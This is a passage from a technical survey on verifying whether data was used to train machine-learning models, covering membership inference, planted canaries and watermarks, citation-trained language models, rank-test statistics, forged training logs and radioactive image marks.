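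Because the test uses a hash, a positive result points to one exact file. If someone resizes a photograph or saves it again, it produces a different companion and the test misses it. For the same reason, a near-duplicate of a training record should not cause a false accusation, an error that Liu and colleagues found in ordinary membership inference on news stories.

It still shows only that the model was trained on the companion. The signal is much stronger than the Song–Shokri detector's, but here too the trainer chooses what to encode.

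### Overfitting on chosen records

A simpler way for a trainer to recognise stolen copies of a model is to make the model fit a few chosen records unusually well and keep the list private. Most black-box ownership marks instead use a backdoor, in which the owner trains the model to give a preset, odd answer to a special input. *Membership Encoding for Black-Box Neural Network Watermarking* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2025) presents an attack that removes such backdoors with little data. It also proposes overfitting the model on part of its own training data, and reports that this method resists backdoor removal, plausibly because the model answers these records correctly and a thief has no odd behaviour to find and train away.

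Xu, Han and Xing (2025), in *EverTracer*, apply the idea to language models. They fine-tune a model, meaning that they continue its training, on 100 ordinary news texts for 10 or 20 passes. They also fine-tune a reference model on 1,000 other texts from the same collection. To test a suspect model, they make slightly altered versions of each of the 100 texts by replacing 30% of the tokens. A model that has memorised a text should find the original much more likely than its altered versions. For a model *M* and a text *x* with altered versions $x_k^{+}$ and $x_k^{-}$, the difference is

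$$v_M(x) = \log p_M(x) - \frac{1}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\log p_M(x_k^{+}) + \log p_M(x_k^{-})\right]$$

The score is $v_{\text{suspect}}(x) - v_{\text{reference}}(x)$, and a high score indicates memorisation. The paper reverses the subtraction but also flags high scores, so either its formula or its rule must have the wrong sign. Subtracting the reference model's value corrects for phrases that are likely under any model. This correction matters a great deal after a thief has fine-tuned the model. In one such case, the test recognised 79% of the texts with the reference model and 12% without it.

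On four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the test recognised 97% to 100% of the texts at an FPR of 5%, with an AUC of about 0.99. Xu and colleagues attribute this to memorisation without "explicit overfitting", but the two differ little when a model sees 100 texts 10 or 20 times. A single exposure left only a weak trace in the OLMo experiment, so the owner mainly adds repetition.

The mark survives some changes to the model better than others. After further fine-tuning on instruction data, the share of texts recognised ranged from 15% to 98%, depending on the model, the marked texts and the new data. Pruning reduced it to between 13% and 72%. Xu and colleagues merged a marked model with an unmarked one, and the test still worked when the marked model made up only a tenth of the mix.

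Even the low figures can be evidence, because the claim concerns all 100 texts together. In an unrelated model, if each text had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, the test would flag about five texts. It would flag 15 or more only about once in 7,000 tries. But the test needs the probability of every token, so it won't work on a service that returns only text. Xu and colleagues didn't test an attack designed to erase the memorised texts.

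### Ownership without changing the model

Some models already memorise enough that the owner doesn't need to add anything. *Membership is Ownership* (Jiang, Xiong et al., 2026) tests this with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The owner trains normally but keeps part of the training set secret, such as 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. To check a suspect model, a verifier with white-box access adds noise to each secret image, uses the model to remove it and measures the error. Errors tend to be lower for images the model was trained on.

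Auxiliary networks trained on non-member images estimate how low the error must be for only one non-member in 1,000 to pass. The verifier then counts how many of the undisclosed images pass. If the model was not trained on them, about 5 of the 5,000 should pass by chance. About 20 passes are enough for a p-value below one in a million. With the owner's CIFAR-10 model, about 75% of members passed. Across seven owner models, the AUC for single images ranged from 0.879 to 0.999.

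The one-in-a-million figure depends on the accuracy of the estimated threshold. If the true false positive rate per image were 0.5% instead of 0.1%, about 25 images would test positive on an innocent model, enough to flag it wrongly. Jiang and colleagues add a second check, which compares the owner's model with public models that weren't trained on the undisclosed images. This confirms that the owner's model has memorised the images, but it doesn't test the suspect model, so it can't correct a threshold that is too lenient for that model.

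This approach does not change image quality, whereas the watermarks in the comparison worsened FID, a standard quality score, by between 0.48 and 4.87 points. But the verifier needs about 100 hours of GPU time to set up the auxiliary networks and 11 minutes for each check. The signal survived light fine-tuning and random changes to the weights. It did not carry over to a new model trained on 50,000 images generated with the stolen model, where the AUC was 0.492, no better than chance.

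Relying on existing memorisation makes sense for a model that has seen the same images many times. A language model trained in a single pass offers its owner much less memorisation to rely on, so it is easier to justify adding repetition, as Xu and colleagues do. Ownership tests can also avoid training data altogether. In *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2026) use prompts that push a model and its descendants towards the same unlikely answer.

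As with the Song–Shokri ownership check, none of these tests shows whether the owner also trained on somebody else's data.

### Predicting the index of a training record

A trainer can also ask the model to name the training record outright. Kayyam, Gopal and Lewis (2025), in *Provenance Networks*, give an image classifier a second output that predicts the input's index, its position in the training set. Their purpose is to explain predictions by pointing to similar training examples. The two outputs share the early layers of the network and train together on the loss

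$$L = \lambda_{\text{class}}\,(-\log \hat{y}_{y}) + \lambda_{\text{index}}\,(-\log \hat{z}_{z})$$

where $\hat{y}_{y}$ is the probability given to the correct class, $\hat{z}_{z}$ is the probability given to the correct index, and both weights λ are 1 in the experiments.

Naming one of 60,000 records takes almost 16 bits, compared with one bit for membership. The output layer also needs a unit for every record. With 60,000 training images, a version of the network that predicts only indices has about 123 million of its 129 million weights in the last layer. To shrink this layer, Kayyam and colleagues tried predicting the class first and then the index within that class, which takes about 6,000 units if the images are split equally among ten classes.

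With one index for the whole dataset, the network identified the correct training image 99.4% of the time on MNIST, 89.9% on CIFAR-10 and 40.3% on CIFAR-100. With a separate index for each class, accuracy was above 98% on all three. On Stanford Dogs, however, accuracy was 46% with separate indexes and 84% with a single index.

Memorising identities can reduce a model's accuracy on its ordinary task. One network predicted only the index of a training image, and the class of that image served as its class prediction. It identified 99.7% of its CIFAR-10 training images but classified only 30% of images correctly. When half of its training targets were the indices of random images of the same class, it identified 47% and classified 65% correctly. Adding a separate output for the class avoids much of the conflict between the two tasks but makes the model larger.

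Kayyam and colleagues trained the networks until index prediction was nearly perfect. They then tested membership on 5,000 training images and 5,000 test images from each of four datasets by comparing the highest probability in the index output. The AUC was close to 1 with the index output and lower with the class output. A near-perfect AUC does not determine how many members the test would find at an FPR of 0.1%.

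The evidence of membership here is the confidence, not the index, because the index output always identifies some training image, even when the input is new, and then it is usually one that looks similar. The loss only rewards the network for recognising its inputs. It doesn't require the class prediction to depend on the identified image, although Kayyam and colleagues describe that image as the one most likely to have contributed to the prediction.

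The index would be more useful to an auditor who assigned the numbers at random before training, on the same principle as the coin-flip split. A few correct indices out of 60,000 would then be strong evidence that the network trained on the numbered records. But the trainer would have to keep the extra output in the released model, and that output is easy to remove.

Scaling is the other obstacle. Kayyam and colleagues suggest indexing only a representative subset, and report that 30% of MNIST was enough for 98.9% classification accuracy. But both outputs were trained on the same subset, so the experiment shows that MNIST can be learned from fewer images. It does not show that a model trained on a large dataset can index a small part of it equally well.

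### Training a language model to cite its sources

For text, the trainer can put the identifier in the training data. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues, 2024) continues pretraining an existing language model on documents that each contain a unique identifier. It then fine-tunes the model on questions about half of the documents, with answers that end in the right identifier. The paper tests whether the model can cite documents from the other half, which the model saw only in pretraining.

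The experiments used TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and 100,000 synthetic documents containing facts about invented people. Each identifier combined the first three letters of each surname in the document, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh". When the identifier appeared once, at the start or end of the document, the model could rarely cite it in an answer. It had apparently learned to link the identifier to the whole text and not to individual facts. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better but increased the training text by about 80%. Each document also had to appear several times in training, with its sentences in different orders.

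With repeated identifiers, the model answered 88.8% of questions correctly and gave the right source first for 47.3% of those answers, or about 42% of all questions. With random eight-digit identifiers, it cited the right source for 39.8% of correct answers.

Training a model to cite real documents is harder. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers and newly written fictional documents, with titles as identifiers. When only the title was appended to each document, 2.4% of a 7-billion-parameter model's citations were correct on questions about scientific papers. Active indexing adds synthetic questions and answers that train the model to go from a title to its facts and from facts to their title. This raised the figure to 32.6%, using about seven times as much synthetic text as original text.

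They also tested how well the model could name a fictional document from different clues. The table shows how often its first choice was correct.

| What the model receives | Title appended | Title appended, more passes | Active indexing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full document | 27.0% | 74.6% | 95.2% |
| Part of the document | 5.8% | 10.6% | 72.8% |
| A question and the correct answer | 8.6% | 6.6% | 66.4% |
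| A question and the model's own answer | 7.8% | 6.0% | 54.2% |

Extra passes helped the model recognise a whole document but not cite it in an answer. A verifier who holds the document would prefer to present the whole text rather than ask about a fact from it, because this recovers far more of what the model stored.

### Whether a citation is evidence of membership

In these systems, a citation adds almost nothing to what the trainer has already disclosed. Khalifa and colleagues force the model to choose from identifiers that appeared in pretraining, and Huang and colleagues restrict it to known titles. Every document the model can cite is therefore a member, even when the citation is wrong. The evidence of membership is the trainer's list of permitted identifiers. A publisher that finds its article cited learns that the article is on that list, but a trainer who wanted to hide the article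 could leave it off.

Without such a list, a model may produce a title it never saw attached to the document, because titles also appear in bibliographies, links and reviews, and some are easy to guess. On questions based on Wikipedia, Huang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model had a citation precision of 20.0% with no indexing, compared with 24.1% when they appended titles. They suggest that the model already knew many Wikipedia titles and could often guess one by naming the subject of the question.

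Guessing explains only part of the performance after active indexing. On the fictional documents, precision was 55.9% when the correct title closely matched the question and answer, and still about 40% when many other titles matched better. The model had learned some real links between facts and titles, but a reader can't tell from a single citation whether the model used such a link or guessed.

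A citation can also be correct without identifying where the answer came from. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) show this in *Cited but Unused* for systems that retrieve documents and give them to the model along with the question. They replaced a fact in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original fact, it must have answered from memory. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test, depending on the model.

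The models cited the passages about as readily for answers from memory as for answers from the passages. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, all 35 answers from memory carried a citation, as did 96% of answers from the passages. Automatic checks of whether the passages supported the claim did no better than chance at distinguishing the two. The experiment used retrieved passages, not pretraining documents, but the same confusion could arise in pretraining, where many documents contain the same fact.

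Random identifiers would make better evidence. If an independent party assigned each document a random eight-digit number and a model later produced the right number without a list to choose from, neither knowledge of the subject nor a well-known title could explain it. This would show that the model had trained on the number together with the document or a copy of it. But the properties that make an identifier good evidence also make it harder to learn. Khalifa and colleagues got better citations from surnames than from random digits, and Huang and colleagues found that titles were easier to memorise than numbers.

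### The privacy cost

Any signal that lets an auditor confirm that a record was in the training set also lets anyone else who can read the signal do the same. This can be harmful even when the record itself looks harmless. If a model was trained only on patients with a rare disease, anyone who can show that a person's record was in the training set learns that person's diagnosis.

Anyone who knows how to generate the companion samples can identify nearly all members with one query each. By comparison, LiRA found about 13% of members on unaltered models at an FPR of 0.1%, using 128 reference models. The same method generates companions for every record, so a single leak of the method exposes the whole training set. An attacker still needs an exact copy of a record to test it, which offers some protection. Chen and Pattabiraman suggest altering records slightly before training so that an attacker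 can't reproduce the hash, but then an auditor with the original records couldn't reproduce it either.

For companion samples and the Song–Shokri detector, only the secrecy of the key prevents an attacker from reading membership as an auditor can. The trainer can't change the key in copies of the model already in circulation. Using the key in a dispute also means giving it to a verifier, who could then test any record they hold. Index prediction has no key, so anyone who can query the index output can see its confidence, and a model that cites its sources reveals them to every user. Differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the model, would protect the people in the data by weakening the membership signal.

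The trainer can reduce the exposure by encoding fewer records or less sensitive ones. Xu and colleagues' 100 news texts reveal little about anyone but are enough to recognise a stolen model. A patient or regulator can't use them to check whether the same model was trained on medical records. For that, the trainer would have to encode the medical records themselves.

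## When a detected signal counts as proof

A verifier who detects a signal must also show that a model not trained on the data would rarely have produced it. Otherwise the trainer can reply that the model happens to behave that way. Zhang and colleagues argue that ordinary membership inference can't meet this requirement for a large commercial model, however good the tests become. Their argument also shows how a deliberately planted signal can meet it.

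### The model nobody can train

Zhang and colleagues define the null hypothesis with a thought experiment. A trainer collects a dataset *D* that includes the disputed data *x*, then flips a coin. On heads, the trainer trains a model on all of *D*, and on tails, removes *x* and trains on the remainder, $D_0$. The null hypothesis is that the coin came up tails. A looser definition, such as "any model not trained on *x*", would cover so many possible training sets that nobody could say how such models usually behave.

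The verifier then chooses a test statistic $T(f,x)$, such as the loss of the model *f* on *x*, and a range of values *S* that count as a positive result. The false positive rate is

$$\text{FPR} = \Pr_{f \sim \text{Train}(D_0)}\big[T(f,x) \in S\big]$$

Here *x* stays fixed and the model varies from one training run to the next. Researchers can measure this rate in a laboratory by training many models without *x*. But an accuser testing a commercial model has only one *f*, doesn't know $D_0$ or the training procedure, and couldn't afford the training runs anyway.

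Counting how many records the test flags among those the one available model can't have been trained on can give the wrong false positive rate (FPR) for a particular record *x*. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which models trained without *x* have a loss of either 0 or 1 on it, with equal probability, and always have a loss of 1 on every other unseen record. The verifier calls a record a member if its loss is below 0.5. The other records never trigger the test, so the estimated FPR is zero, but the true FPR for *x* is 50%.

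### Why later data, matched data and drafts fall short

The easiest non-member records to find are those published after the model's training data ended. But a test that uses them may only be distinguishing old text from new, the flaw behind some of the high AUCs mentioned earlier. Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *LLM Dataset Inference* with Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. In a benchmark that compares Wikipedia articles from before and after 2023, they replaced the older articles with ones the Pythia developers had held out of training. Neither group now contained any members, yet a popular membership test still separated them with an AUC of 0.7.

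A more careful accuser can compare records from just before and just after the cutoff date. Meeus and colleagues, whose work Zhang and colleagues discuss, did this for OpenLLaMA, a model with a cutoff of February 2023, using papers from the preprint server arXiv. Simple classifiers couldn't tell the two months' papers apart, which made the comparison fairer. This method only helps an owner whose data appeared close to the cutoff. If the trainer collected its arXiv papers much earlier, none of the "before" papers are members, and the test finds nothing even if the model was trained on thousands of older ones. Some developers add newer data without changing the official cutoff, so some of the "after" papers may be members.

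Maini and colleagues propose using unpublished drafts instead. An author gives an arbiter some published text and some private drafts, and the arbiter checks whether the model treats them differently. Zhang and colleagues raise two objections. Final versions tend to be more polished and complete than drafts, so a model could treat them differently without having been trained on either. Publishing a text also changes what other people write, which changes the model's training data even if the trainer leaves out the text itself.

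Their example for the second objection is Harry Potter. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". Both first names and both surnames are about equally common in Britain. A company then trains a model on Wikipedia and other freely licensed text, and removes every excerpt from the books. The model will almost certainly still assign a lower loss to the published text than to the same text with "Leo Osborne" in it, because its training data includes encyclopedia entries, reviews and news about Harry Potter. The test would wrongly indicate that the company had trained on the books.

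Estimating the FPR correctly would require retraining the model on the data that would exist if Rowling had published the other name. That would mean changing every mention of Harry Potter on the web and adjusting everything the books influenced. The name in this example was drawn at random, but that alone does not make the test sound.

### The rank test

Zhang and colleagues' solution is to randomise the data instead of the model. Before publication, the owner draws *x* uniformly at random from a set of candidates $\mathcal{X}$, for example all nine-digit numbers. After training, the verifier computes the model's loss on every candidate and ranks them from lowest to highest. The test is positive if the true *x* is among the first *k*. If the model is independent of the draw, then

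$$\text{FPR} \le \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of candidates.

The proof is short. Take any fixed model *f*. However strange its losses are, at most *k* candidates can occupy the first *k* places, as long as tied candidates all take the worst place in the tie. The owner drew *x* without regard to *f*, so the chance of having drawn one of those candidates is at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$. This is true of every possible model, so it is also true on average over models:

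$$\Pr[\text{rank}(f,x,\mathcal{X}) \le k] = \mathbb{E}_f\Big[\Pr_x\big[\text{rank}(f,x,\mathcal{X}) \le k \mid f\big]\Big] \le \mathbb{E}_f\left[\frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}\right] = \frac{k}{|\mathcal{X}|}$$

The proof doesn't depend on the training data, the architecture or the quality of the model. The verifier doesn't need to train a second model, because the randomness comes from the draw, and the claimant knows how the draw worked. The example with the 50% error rate is also no longer a problem. One candidate may still have an unusually low loss by accident, but the probability that the owner drew that candidate is only $1/|\mathcal{X}|$.

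The bound depends on two assumptions:

- The owner drew the mark uniformly at random from the candidates.
- The model is independent of the draw unless it trained on the mark.

Drafts usually violate the first assumption, because authors publish the version they think is best. Harry Potter violates the second, because people discuss and imitate it. A meaningless canary is more likely to satisfy both assumptions, since nobody has a reason to do that.

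### Two worked examples

Suppose a publisher draws one identifier from 1,000 equally likely ones and puts it in an article. The suspect model later gives that identifier the lowest loss of all 1,000. Its rank *k* is 1, so *p* = 1/1,000 = 0.001. If it had ranked twentieth, *p* would have been 0.02. One identifier from this set can never give a *p*-value below 0.001, however thoroughly the model has memorised it, so the publisher should base the number of candidates on the level of proof required.

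If the set of candidates is very large, the verifier can use a random sample of it. A true nine-digit number that ranks above 999 others drawn at random also gives *p* = 0.001.

The second example uses many weak signals. An editor prepares two versions of each of 100 articles, flips a coin to decide which to publish, and keeps the other private. The model later assigns a lower loss to the published version in 65 of the 100 pairs. For a model that is independent of the coin flips, each pair is another fair coin flip, so

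$$p = \sum_{j=65}^{100} \binom{100}{j}\frac{1}{2^{100}} \approx 0.002$$

A single pair is weak evidence, because a model that wasn't trained on the text would still score the published version higher half the time. This holds even if one version is better, since a coin flip decides which one is published. The versions should differ only in ways that readers won't quote, or the model could learn the published wording from quotations.

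Each coin flip provides only one independent observation. If the verifier cut each of 100 articles into 20 passages and treated them as 2,000 independent pairs, the *p*-value would be far too small.

### Random choices in trainer-side encoding

The same argument works for signals that a trainer writes, as long as part of the signal is drawn at random. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (Poursiami, Soleiman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using classifiers that represent each class by a vector with thousands of dimensions. A secret key generates 50 artificial inputs and a random label for each. The owner trains the model on these pairs along with its ordinary data, and later checks how many of the labels a suspect model returns.

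With ten classes, a model that is independent of the key matches each label with probability 1/10. Because the labels are random, this holds even if the model puts every strange input in the same class. Chance gives about 5 matches out of 50, and 14 or more happen about 0.03% of the time. Poursiami and colleagues checked the calculation with 36,000 trials per dataset using unrelated keys. At a nominal false-positive limit of 0.1%, between 0.014% and 0.067% of the trials passed. In the two types of classifier that learn by correcting their mistakes, the genuine keys matched at least 47.7 of the 50 labels on average.

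For the Song–Shokri detector, either the coin-flip split described earlier or the seed could serve as the canary. With the seed, the verifier would build one detector from the true seed and 999 from other random seeds, then rank them by how well they separate the encoded set from comparable records. This would remove the need for control tests on independently trained models, because anything about the photographs that makes them easy to separate would help the other 999 detectors just as much.

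Chen and Pattabiraman's companion samples involve no random draw to test, since each companion depends only on its record's hash. An auditor could add one by drawing a secret number and having the code hash it together with each record. The verifier would then compare the model's loss on the true companions with its loss on companions generated from 999 other numbers. Nobody has tested either design, but the bound on the false positive rate would apply to both.

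The party that benefits from a positive result should not make the random draw. In an ownership dispute, the trainer is the claimant, so a court, an auditor or a public source of randomness should supply the draw.

In a dispute over data use, the accused trainer is also the one who writes the signal. The data owner or an auditor can make the draw, but has to give it to the trainer, so the model may depend on the draw for reasons other than training on the disputed records. A positive result would show that the key went into the training run, but not that the trainer used the records themselves. A negative result wouldn't clear the trainer, because the rank test limits false accusations but not missed detections. With a mark in published data, a positive result is stronger evidence that the trainer used the data, because the trainer receives the draw only as part of it.

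### False claims

The simplest fraud is to invent the mark after the model has been trained. A claimant could search its own archive for a string to which the suspect model assigns a high probability, then claim to have drawn it at random from 1,000 alternatives. Choosing unlikely alternatives would make the result look stronger. To prevent this, the claimant should have to register a timestamped hash, like the one Riaño and colleagues require for ownership keys, before the model exists. For a rank test, the hash has to cover the mark, the full set of candidates and the exact test. It should also cover a long random string, because otherwise anyone could find a nine-digit mark by hashing all one billion possibilities.

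A claimant can also try many keys. A model that was not trained on the data still passes a test at *p* = 0.001 once in 1,000 tries, so 100 independent keys have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm, and 1,000 keys have a 63% chance. An honest publisher that tests one key on 50 models likewise has about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm. A standard correction is to multiply the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests.

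Commitments help prevent cherry-picking only if the judge can count them. A hash hides its contents, so a dishonest claimant could register 1,000 keys under different names and reveal only the one that happens to give the strongest signal. Allowing only one registered key per dataset would prevent this, as would a register that shows how many keys each claimant has registered.

A commitment also doesn't prove that the mark was random. A publisher could pick 123-456-789 as its "random" identifier and register it years in advance. Many language models would rank that number near the top without having seen the publisher's articles, so the *p*-value would be meaningless even though the timestamp was genuine. Liu and colleagues trace their successful false claims to the same weakness: the accuser gets to choose the evidence. A cryptographic proof that the accuser ran the prescribed steps correctly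 doesn't fix this, because the accuser can rig the inputs before those steps begin. One of their remedies is for the judge to generate the evidence. For a canary, a public draw like the one suggested for the Song–Shokri seed would serve the same purpose.

Dataset inference is harder to protect. In its original form, for classifiers, it compares a model's confidence on the claimant's training data with its confidence on public data. In their Amazon trial, Liu and colleagues applied it to a public collection of face photographs. The normalised effect size was 0.0, which suggests that Amazon hadn't trained on the collection. They then altered the photographs slightly to raise the model's confidence, and the effect size rose to 99.9, far above their strictest threshold of 20. A judge can't solve this by generating the evidence, because the evidence is the claimant's own dataset.

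### False denials

Trainers can also fake evidence. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri, 2023) shows how a trainer can produce a "proof of repudiation", a training log indicating that the model could have been trained without the disputed record.

An accurate training log lists the small batch of records used at each step and includes saved copies of the weights. A verifier checks the log by repeating some of the steps and confirming that the weights come out nearly the same. The trainer can forge a log by replacing every batch that contains the disputed record. For each replacement, the trainer draws 200 random batches without the record and picks the one whose effect on the weights is closest to that of the original. The resulting changes in the weights are small enough to fall within the tolerance that the verifier must allow for differences between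 computers.

Kong and colleagues report valid repudiations for at least 98.8% of MNIST's training images and 87.8% of CIFAR-10's. The forged models had nearly the same weights as the originals, and five membership tests gave the same results on both. The models were small image classifiers with 62,000 to 5.75 million weights, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a large language model.

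Such a log is a strong reply to ordinary membership inference. The accuser claims that the model's behaviour on *x* would be unusual if it hadn't been trained on *x*, and the trainer uses the log to show a verifiable way to reach the same behaviour without *x*. The accuser can't bound the false positive rate, so the court has no error rate to weigh against the log.

A forged training log is a much weaker defense when the evidence is a random canary. The forged model behaves like the original, so it also ranks the true identifier first among 1,000. The trainer has to claim that this is a coincidence, which still has a probability of at most 0.001. The log doesn't change that probability, because the trainer chose the substitute batches to imitate the canary's effect, so they depend on which identifier was drawn.

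Canaries may also be harder to repudiate. The forgery needs other records that push the weights in nearly the same direction, and Kong and colleagues say that it fails for records unlike the rest of the data. They prove, for a simple classifier trained on one record at a time, that no substitute has the same effect if the disputed record lies outside a subspace that contains all the others. A random string is unusual text, though it may be less unusual if many publishers add similar ones.

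### The case for dataset inference without marks

Passive dataset inference uses only the traces that training happens to leave. Its defenders have a practical argument as well as a statistical one. Most of the text in current disputes contains no planted canary, and nobody can add one to a model that already exists, so if only planted marks count as proof, most owners have no remedy against the models already on the market.

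The method of Maini and colleagues needs a suspect set and a private set of comparable text that the trainer can't have seen. The arbiter computes 52 membership scores for each text and uses half of the data to learn which scores separate the two sets. On the other half, the arbiter combines those scores and tests whether the two sets' averages differ. The method detected the training data with a *p*-value below 0.1 on all 20 parts of the Pile, the public collection used to train Pythia. When both sets contained only unseen text, *p* was always above 0.1. The test needed at most 1,000 texts per set, and about 100 were enough for more than half of the parts.

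These results are good evidence that pooling weak scores works. They are weaker evidence about a publisher's drafts, because the Pile comes with a matching held-out portion and few publishers have one. With a limit of 0.1, one innocent trainer in ten would also be accused even if every assumption held. The private set is also hard to replace because, as *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) points out, the source of the data may no longer be available to produce more.

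Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested how much the match between the suspect and unseen data matters. On samples from the Pile, dataset inference was right in 28 of 32 cases, and in all four errors it missed data the model had been trained on. They then used it to check whether OLMo 2 had been trained on public benchmarks, with each benchmark's test questions as the unseen set. It wrongly reported training on two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP, for all three sizes of the model, probably because the training and test questions differed in difficulty or style. Across three detection methods and 25 models, only 201 of 335 results were correct.

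*On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) had earlier found a related problem in the original version of dataset inference for classifiers. The method tends to wrongly flag independent models trained on different data from the same distribution, so owners can't rely on it if their data resembles everybody else's.

Even a random split may not prevent false positives. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) randomly divided one author's blog posts into three groups. They trained a model on one group, then used dataset inference to compare the other two. The test falsely indicated that the model had been trained on held-out posts, with *p*-values of 0.002 or less. The researchers attribute this to differences in topic between the posts. A likely reason the random split didn't prevent the error is that it assigned whole posts while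 the test counted passages, and passages from the same post aren't independent.

Their solution is to generate the comparison text. A language model trained on part of the author's writing completes the openings of other passages, and the real endings of those passages serve as the suspect set. Because synthetic text is never quite like the original, they train two classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones. One uses only the text, and the other also uses the suspect model's membership scores. If the second does better, the scores must add information, which suggests that the suspect model was trained on the real endings.

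This fixed the blog example, with *p* = 0.01 for posts the model had seen and 0.13 for posts it hadn't. It also correctly classified seen and unseen text from 16 parts of the Pile at a threshold of 0.05. But for four of the 16, the *p*-value on unseen text was only between 0.06 and 0.09, so the earlier work's looser threshold of 0.1 would have wrongly flagged that text as seen.

The method also needs a lot of text. Zarzecki and colleagues found that with only 2,000 documents per collection, it detected none of 16 samples used in training and wrongly flagged 4 of 16 unseen ones. When the generator had trained on nearly the whole collection, the method detected 7 of the 16 samples used in training and wrongly flagged none of the unseen ones.

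Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2025) challenge the claim that nobody can bound the errors. Their paper, *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control*, offers a guarantee on the false discovery rate, the expected share of non-members among the records a test flags. The guarantee still requires some knowledge of how the model behaves on non-members, which Zhang and colleagues say an outsider lacks. *idSCD* (2026), which looks for traces of datasets in a model's weights, claims less, describing its results as statistical evidence and not definitive proof, especially in legal settings.

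The strongest reply is that the random draws the rank test needs already exist in data that nobody marked. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models*, point out that web text and code contain many random-looking strings, such as file hashes, shortened links and cryptocurrency addresses. The format of each type is public, so a verifier can generate as many equally likely alternatives as needed, even long after training.

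The method compares each real identifier with 127 generated ones. If the model never saw the real identifiers, their ranks should be spread evenly from 1 to 128, and a standard test checks whether they are. With 100 identifiers per dataset, all 31 tests on training data gave *p*-values of 0.0031 or less. The seven tests on unseen data gave values from 0.066 to 0.96, so none was a false positive at the 0.01 threshold. Seven tests are too few to establish a low false positive rate, but here the bound on that rate comes mainly from the randomness of the identifiers.

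When Rossi and colleagues generated alternatives that didn't quite match the originals, for instance in capitalization, the test wrongly flagged models that hadn't been trained on the originals. They also extend the idea to school mathematics problems by replacing the numbers with random ones, which is harder to justify because people who write such problems don't choose numbers uniformly at random.

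Natural identifiers can also violate the other assumption of the rank test. Programmers copy file hashes into forum posts and other projects, and a busy cryptocurrency address may appear on thousands of pages, so a model could learn these strings without seeing the claimant's copy. A careful verifier would use only identifiers that appear nowhere else, which may leave a small archive with too few. An owner who hasn't yet published can avoid this shortage by adding random marks.

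## Marking images before they are released

A data owner can write a signal into a model without access to the training run, because ordinary training teaches the model to use any image feature that lowers the loss, even one with no real connection to the task. *Data Isotopes for Data Provenance in DNNs* (Wenger, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how a classifier trained on photographs of wolves in snow may learn that snow indicates a wolf. An owner can exploit the same weakness by adding a faint pattern to the images before releasing them.

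Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2020) point out in *Radioactive data* that the ordinary watermarks used to track copies of a photograph leave no usable trace in a model, because they don't help it classify anything. To affect training, a mark must either help predict the label or make the image unusual enough for the model to memorise.

### A random direction in feature space

Radioactive data takes the first approach. An image classifier typically has a feature extractor φ, which turns an image *x* into a list of *d* numbers, and a final layer with one weight vector $w_i$ for each class. The score for class *i* is $w_i^\top \phi(x)$, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score.

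For each class, the owner draws a random direction *u* of length 1 in this *d*-dimensional space. The owner then changes the pixels of some images in that class so that their features move along *u*. A network that the owner already has serves as φ. If $\Delta = \phi(\tilde{x})-\phi(x)$ is the change in features, the altered image $\tilde{x}$ minimises

$$\lambda_1\|\tilde{x}-x\|_2 + \lambda_2\|\Delta\|_2 - u^\top\Delta$$

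The last term rewards movement along *u*. The other two penalise changes to the pixels and changes to the features in any direction, and a hard limit caps the change to each pixel. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, the typical change was about 2 brightness levels out of 255, which is too small to see, and the images kept their correct labels.

When someone trains on these images, each update moves the weight vector of a class towards the features of that class. Those features now include a small component along *u*, so the weight vector gradually tilts in that direction. To test a model, the owner measures the tilt with the cosine similarity

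$$c(u,w) = \frac{u^\top w}{\|w\|_2}$$

If the model never trained on the marked images, *w* is independent of *u*. The cosine then has mean 0 and variance 1/*d*, and for any τ ≥ 0

$$\Pr[c(u,w)\ge\tau] = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[1 - I_{\tau^2}\big(\tfrac{1}{2},\tfrac{d-1}{2}\big)\Big]$$

where *I* is the regularised incomplete beta function. (The published formula gives $I_{\tau^2}$ alone, which can't be right, because it would make the probability zero at τ = 0 instead of one half.) With 512 features, as in the small network ResNet-18, the standard deviation is 0.044. A cosine of 0.1 has a *p*-value of about 0.012, and a cosine of 0.2 has one of about 1 in 400,000.

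Like the rank test, this calculation relies on the owner's random draw and needs no models trained without the data.

The directions for different classes are independent, so the owner can pool the evidence with Fisher's method. For *k* classes with *p*-values $p_1,\dots,p_k$, the statistic

$$Z = -2\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln p_i$$

follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom under the null hypothesis. Pooling makes a large difference. A *p*-value of 0.3 is unremarkable for one class, but if all 1,000 classes had a *p*-value of 0.3, the combined value would be below one in a billion.

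A trainer who starts from scratch gets a different feature extractor, whose 512 numbers need not match the owner's. Sablayrolles and colleagues handle this by running unmarked images through both networks and fitting a matrix that converts the suspect's features into the owner's. They then use the matrix to express the suspect's weight vectors in the owner's feature space and compare them with *u*.

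The table gives the base-10 logarithm of the combined *p*-value for networks trained on ImageNet, so −6.9 means a *p*-value of about one in eight million. A ResNet-18 produced the marks in every case.

| Suspect model | 1% marked | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
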